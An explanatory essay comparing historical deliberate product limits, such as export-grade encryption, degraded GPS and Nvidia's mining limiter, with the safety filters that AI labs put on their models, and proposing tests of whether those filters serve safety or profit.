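In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, which an eavesdropper can try to find by testing every possible value. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, while a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many for any computer to test. From 1992 the government readily approved exports with 40-bit keys, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit edition for the American market and a 40-bit edition for most of the world.

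The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. Software companies lobbied against the rule because foreign customers who wanted full-strength encryption could buy it from foreign makers. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with the weak edition in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

In 1997 the US government made an exception for banks. Export browsers now contained strong encryption but used it only with websites that presented a special certificate, which companies such as VeriSign could issue to approved financial institutions. This was a kind of trusted access that checked the website instead of the user. It also meant that every export copy contained the restricted feature, just as every early i486SX contained a disabled floating-point unit. Fortify, a free Australian program, enabled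 the strong encryption for all websites.

The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. VeriSign kept selling the special certificates at a premium for years to sites that wanted to serve visitors with old browsers, so it was still earning money from the limit after the limit had stopped serving a security purpose.

Many websites also kept supporting the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them. The first, FREAK, targeted RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Export rules had capped that number at 512 bits. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The website would send one, and a bug in many browsers made them accept it. By then, splitting a 512-bit number took less than a day and about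 $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including the National Security Agency's, would still supply such a key.

Logjam, which became public two months later, was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key using a large public prime number. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of those used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculation on one prime, the researchers needed only a minute or two to break a connection that used it.

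Export-grade keys did this damage because they gave customers weaker protection. An AI filter withholds help instead, which doesn't expose customers to eavesdroppers. A lab that hosts its model can also retire an old filter by itself, whereas many website owners had to act to get rid of export-grade keys.

### The degraded GPS signal

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the satellite appears about 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. In March 1990 the US military began deliberately adding such errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers were then accurate to about 100 metres, instead of 20 or better, while military receivers could remove the errors.

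The government added errors to the civilian GPS signal to stop enemies from aiming weapons with it. It could not have been sorting customers by price, because the signal was free. Within months it switched the errors off for the Gulf War, the first large war in which they might have mattered, because its forces were short of military receivers and many soldiers were using civilian ones.

Civilians got around the limit with differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location compares its true position with the one the satellites give and broadcasts the correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, so it was paying to remove errors that another part of the government was adding. Surveyors bought correction equipment too, so the limit did create some sales, though not for the organisation that imposed it.

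President Clinton ended the practice in early May 2000. By then the military had shown it could deny the civilian signal in a single region without degrading it for everyone else. The White House expected the market for GPS products to double within three years, from $8 billion to $16 billion. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the errors, which made its promise much harder to break.

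Security had always been the only reason for this limit, and the government dropped it once workarounds were common and a more precise replacement was available. Anthropic made a similar, smaller change when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter from most of the subject to fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter worked rather like an AI classifier, though it had no safety purpose. Graphics processors draw the images in video games, but they were also good at the repetitive calculations that earned people a cryptocurrency called ether, and miners were buying up the cards that gamers wanted. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's mining speed when it detected the pattern of ether mining, without slowing games.

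Nvidia introduced separate mining cards at the same time. It said they used chips that did not meet the specification for its gaming cards. The mining cards had no video output, so miners who quit could not resell them to gamers. That suited Nvidia, because a glut of second-hand mining cards had hurt its sales after an earlier mining boom ended in 2018.

This sorted customers in a way close to McAfee's ideal, since gamers lost nothing and miners lost half of what they wanted. Still, the mining cards brought in only $550 million in the year to January 2022, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, and their quarterly sales fell from a peak of $266 million to $24 million.

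The limiter did not work for long either. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a driver that disabled it on the RTX 3060. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ether mining ended that September, and Nvidia reportedly removed the now unnecessary limiter from its drivers the following month.

### Nvidia's chips for China

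Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the AI chips that China can buy, mainly to hold back China's military use of AI. The first rules applied to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia cut the A100's exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did much the same to its next chip to make the H800. Both were damaged goods, or nearly, because Nvidia could have sold the full chips elsewhere.

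Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips were also a poor security measure. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models of the time. The US government restricted both chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but kept very fast memory. Fast memory matters a lot when a finished model is answering requests. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

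The government wanted the chips sold to China to be less capable, while Nvidia wanted to keep as much of their value as the rule allowed. Because the rule set fixed numerical limits, Nvidia could choose what to weaken. It chose what its customers would miss least, which helped sales but undermined the government's security aim.

The government has since allowed sales of an older chip, the H200, in its full form. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. The arrangement includes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going to China, so the government earns money from sales it restricts for security reasons.

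This time Beijing restricted imports of the H200, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2% of the $107.6 billion it reported for its data centre business. Nvidia has now stopped shipping these chips to China and has not explained why.

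### What critics suspect about AI tiers

The limited AI tiers have existed for only months, so there have been few chances to see what a laboratory does when a reason for a limit disappears. Critics have had to infer motives from other evidence.

Some think that restricting a model is a way to advertise it. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because according to Axios it was finishing a similar model in April that it also planned to give to only a small set of companies. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that in 2019 OpenAI promoted its language model GPT-2 while withholding it, saying that people could use it for disinformation and spam. The public later welcomed far stronger models. The article nevertheless says Anthropic's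 caution may be justified.

A warning about a model can be true even if it also advertises the model, so any publicity Anthropic gained from limiting Mythos Preview does not make the limit unnecessary. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real, whereas the case for withholding GPT-2 rested on a prediction about how people would use it.

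The timing of Fable 5 also raised suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before selling a public version, Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Forrester thought a laboratory so close to a share sale was never going to withhold its best model indefinitely. However, Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, and it built new ones before releasing Fable 5. The share sale gives Anthropic a motive to release Fable 5 quickly, but not to restrict Mythos.

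Scarce computing capacity is another possible reason for restricting a model. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos Preview to everyone, a safety restriction would have been a flattering way to present the shortage. This is plausible for the two months before Fable 5, because the Preview was expensive and may have been costly to run. But a shortage explains the later filters poorly. It gives a company reason to limit how much customers use, as Anthropic openly did when it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans, but blocking questions about viruses saves very little capacity, particularly when another model answers them.

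The suspicion that laboratories use safety to hamper rivals has the most support. Fable 5 shipped with two safeguards that mainly affect other AI developers. One detects distillation, and the other, which Anthropic at first kept hidden, limits help with building frontier models. Goldman reported that Dean Ball wrote that the second safeguard greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher who had complained about the biology filter, thought concentrating such abilities in a few companies would slow science and be bad for humanity on balance.

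Anthropic has a safety argument for both. It says it had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the developers could release the copies without safeguards. The distillation filter also protects Anthropic's sales, so it is the clearest candidate for a limit on Fable 5 that serves both safety and profit.

### What the laboratories answer

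Anthropic can answer the charge of price discrimination by pointing out that Mythos and Fable have had the same price through three versions. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the 20% price cut in November applied to both. If Anthropic were using the filter to find customers who would pay more, one would expect it to charge them more.

The argument is weaker for the period before June. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. The restricted model was therefore expensive then, at five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models, although Anthropic also gave the first users up to $100 million in credits. Mythos and Fable may have had equal prices since then partly because approved customers can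 send their ordinary work to Fable, which would make it hard to charge more for Mythos.

Anthropic's other reply is that its caution has cost it sales. Dario Amodei made this argument in October, after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of behaving as though it only wanted to win the race to superintelligence. Calvin's nine complaints included a $500 billion deal for computing power and quiet changes to safety commitments, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost the company something. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that these included holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control.

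Four months is a long time in this industry, and turning away paying customers is costly. But how much Anthropic gave up by holding Mythos back depends on what it would otherwise have done. In April Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. It had been testing the model internally and with an even smaller group. Withholding an AI model can also be profitable in itself while no rival can match it, as in Besanson's economic model.

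Restraint can also benefit a company financially. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and the pause on general release of new frontier models, and the share price jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's movement doesn't show that investors liked the restraint itself. They may have read it as a sign of how strong the next model was, in which case the restraint would again have worked as advertising.

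Amodei's own theory predicts that safety will sometimes be good for business. The November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and push other companies to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If this works as described, a limit that reduces sales may make up some of the loss by attracting better staff. The lost sales are then weaker evidence of a selfless motive. They better support the view that Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to spend money on it.

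The third reply is outside testing, which is somewhat persuasive for the cyber filter. A limit that exists only to divide a market doesn't have to survive a determined attack, and Intel never paid anyone to try reconnecting a floating-point unit. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its cyber filter and disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress against it. It would have had little reason to do so if the limit were only for show. But the same launch post described no such tests of the distillation filter. Outsiders also have no say in where the filters go. Forrester noted that Anthropic alone decides what counts as acceptable risk for security and research teams around the world, without any real public oversight.

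### Selling the results of a restricted ability

Anthropic doesn't charge extra for Mythos, but through Claude Security, its code-scanning service, it sells the model's output to customers it has not approved to use the model directly. The service went into public testing on 30 April 2026, running on Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). The scans moved to Mythos 5 in August and now run on Mythos 5.2.

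Customers get each suggested patch with the type of weakness and ratings for severity and confidence. Their programmers apply the patch using Claude Code with whatever models they already have, and a person must approve every change. Anthropic charges its usual token rate for the scan but offers the service only to customers on its Enterprise plan, which gives companies a reason to choose that plan and spend more on it.

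This could tempt Anthropic to keep its filters tight for longer than safety requires. The harder it is for customers to use Mythos directly, the more attractive a service that runs it for them becomes. Fear of AI-assisted attacks also helps to sell scans, and Anthropic makes the kind of models that attackers would like to use.

But a laboratory that cared only about safety might well build the same service, because it gives defenders most of the benefit while denying them the means to attack, so the product fits both explanations. Anthropic's other releases are more informative. On 1 September, eleven days after moving the scans to Mythos 5, it released Fable 5.1, which lets ordinary customers search for vulnerabilities themselves. Opus 5 had allowed this in source code since July, at half the price. Both releases were poor decisions if Anthropic wanted to make Claude Security the only good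 tool for finding flaws.

In August, Anthropic favoured its own service in one respect by making Mythos 5 available in Claude Security immediately, while telling the security companies that build on its models to expect it soon. The reason could be innocent, since a laboratory can monitor its own product more closely than another company's. But those companies also compete with Claude Security, so a long delay would have given Anthropic an advantage unrelated to how dangerous the scans were.

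Competition, by contrast, pushes laboratories to loosen their limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that loosening a filter would win a laboratory $10 million in profit from its rivals and cause $30 million in expected damage to strangers. If the laboratory would bear only $2 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost trust, it gains $8 million by loosening the filter. Its rivals then have the same reason to loosen theirs. Once they all have, each laboratory may have the same customers as before but be worse off by its share of the damage, while strangers bear the rest.

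Amodei acknowledged this in September, writing that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse. The same pressure was visible around the release of Fable 5.1. Axios described the lower costs, fewer interruptions and new privacy arrangements as Anthropic's efforts to keep customers while people were expecting OpenAI's Astra. Some loosening only corrects mistakes, such as a filter that blocks schoolwork and protects nobody. The danger is that a laboratory under pressure will keep loosening its limits after it has corrected those mistakes.

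### Tests of motive

Outsiders can't see a company's reasons for limiting a product, but a limit meant to make money should differ in some observable ways from one meant for safety.

If payment alone removes a limit, the limit is there to earn money. Intel would sell a 487SX to anyone. Nvidia never put the mining limiter on its most expensive gaming card of 2021, the RTX 3090, so a miner with enough money could buy full speed. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to lift their cyber limits just because a customer offers to pay.

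The limit's place in the product range also helps show its purpose. A seller sorting customers by price limits the cheap version and leaves the expensive one intact, while a seller worried about misuse has to limit every version that has the dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both filter their flagship models, and they also filter cheaper ones when those become capable enough.

A safety limit should mainly obstruct people who might do harm, and its maker should be willing to follow a similar rule itself.

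| Limit | Can payment alone remove it? | Where is it in the range? | Who loses most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point unit in the early i486SX | Yes | Cheap version only | Buyers who won't pay for the DX |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Yes | All but the most expensive gaming cards | Miners |
| Cyber filters on Fable and Astra | No | Flagship and cheaper models | Attackers, and security workers without approval |
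| Biology filter on Fable | No | Flagship model | Biologists without approval |
| Distillation filter on Fable | No | Flagship model | Developers of competing models |
| Frontier-development limit on Fable | No | Flagship model | Developers of competing models |

The cyber and biology filters do well on all of these. Drug companies would probably pay a good deal for unrestricted help with molecular design. Yet Anthropic kept the limits on molecular design when it loosened the rest of the biology filter, and it sends researchers through its vetting programme instead.

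The frontier-development limit does worst on the last test. As Jeremy Howard objected in June, Anthropic still uses its own best model for AI research. Its justification is that other developers might be less careful, but any leading company could say that. Amodei has since proposed legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and supporting it is a better sign than the filter. It would be better still if Anthropic let an outside body decide which requests the filter should catch.

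Distillation is harder to judge. Anthropic would probably have built this filter even if copying posed no danger, because almost any company would protect a product that cost so much to develop. It would probably also have built the filter if copying were dangerous but cost the company nothing. When either reason is enough, asking which is the real one has no useful answer, and it makes more sense to ask how many legitimate customers the filter blocks.

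Changes over time offer another, messier test. A safety limit should loosen when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and a commercial limit should loosen when a competitor offers customers a better deal. Both often happen at once, because the competitor's model may also give attackers that help. Which parts a laboratory loosens is more revealing. Fable 5.1 gained permission to find vulnerabilities, which Opus 5 could already do about as well as Mythos 5, but not to write exploits, where Mythos 5 was still well ahead of Opus 5. Someone concerned about uplift would draw the line there, whereas a company concerned only about complaints might have allowed more.

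Tightening a limit is stronger evidence of a safety motive than loosening one, because tightening usually reduces sales. OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards with GPT-6.2 before it had a fuller version to offer anyone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the company's pause as a way to let safety measures catch up. While the pause lasts, Anthropic has no new frontier model to sell to the general public. The stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June is weaker evidence, because the government was keeping the model off the market at the time and the classifier helped to bring it back.

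A company that expects tests like these can arrange to pass some of them. The hardest one to pass this way will come if another company releases an open-weight model as strong as Mythos Preview. Fable's filter on the same abilities will then add very little protection. If Anthropic keeps the filter anyway and steers blocked customers to Claude Security, the commercial explanation will look much stronger than it does now.
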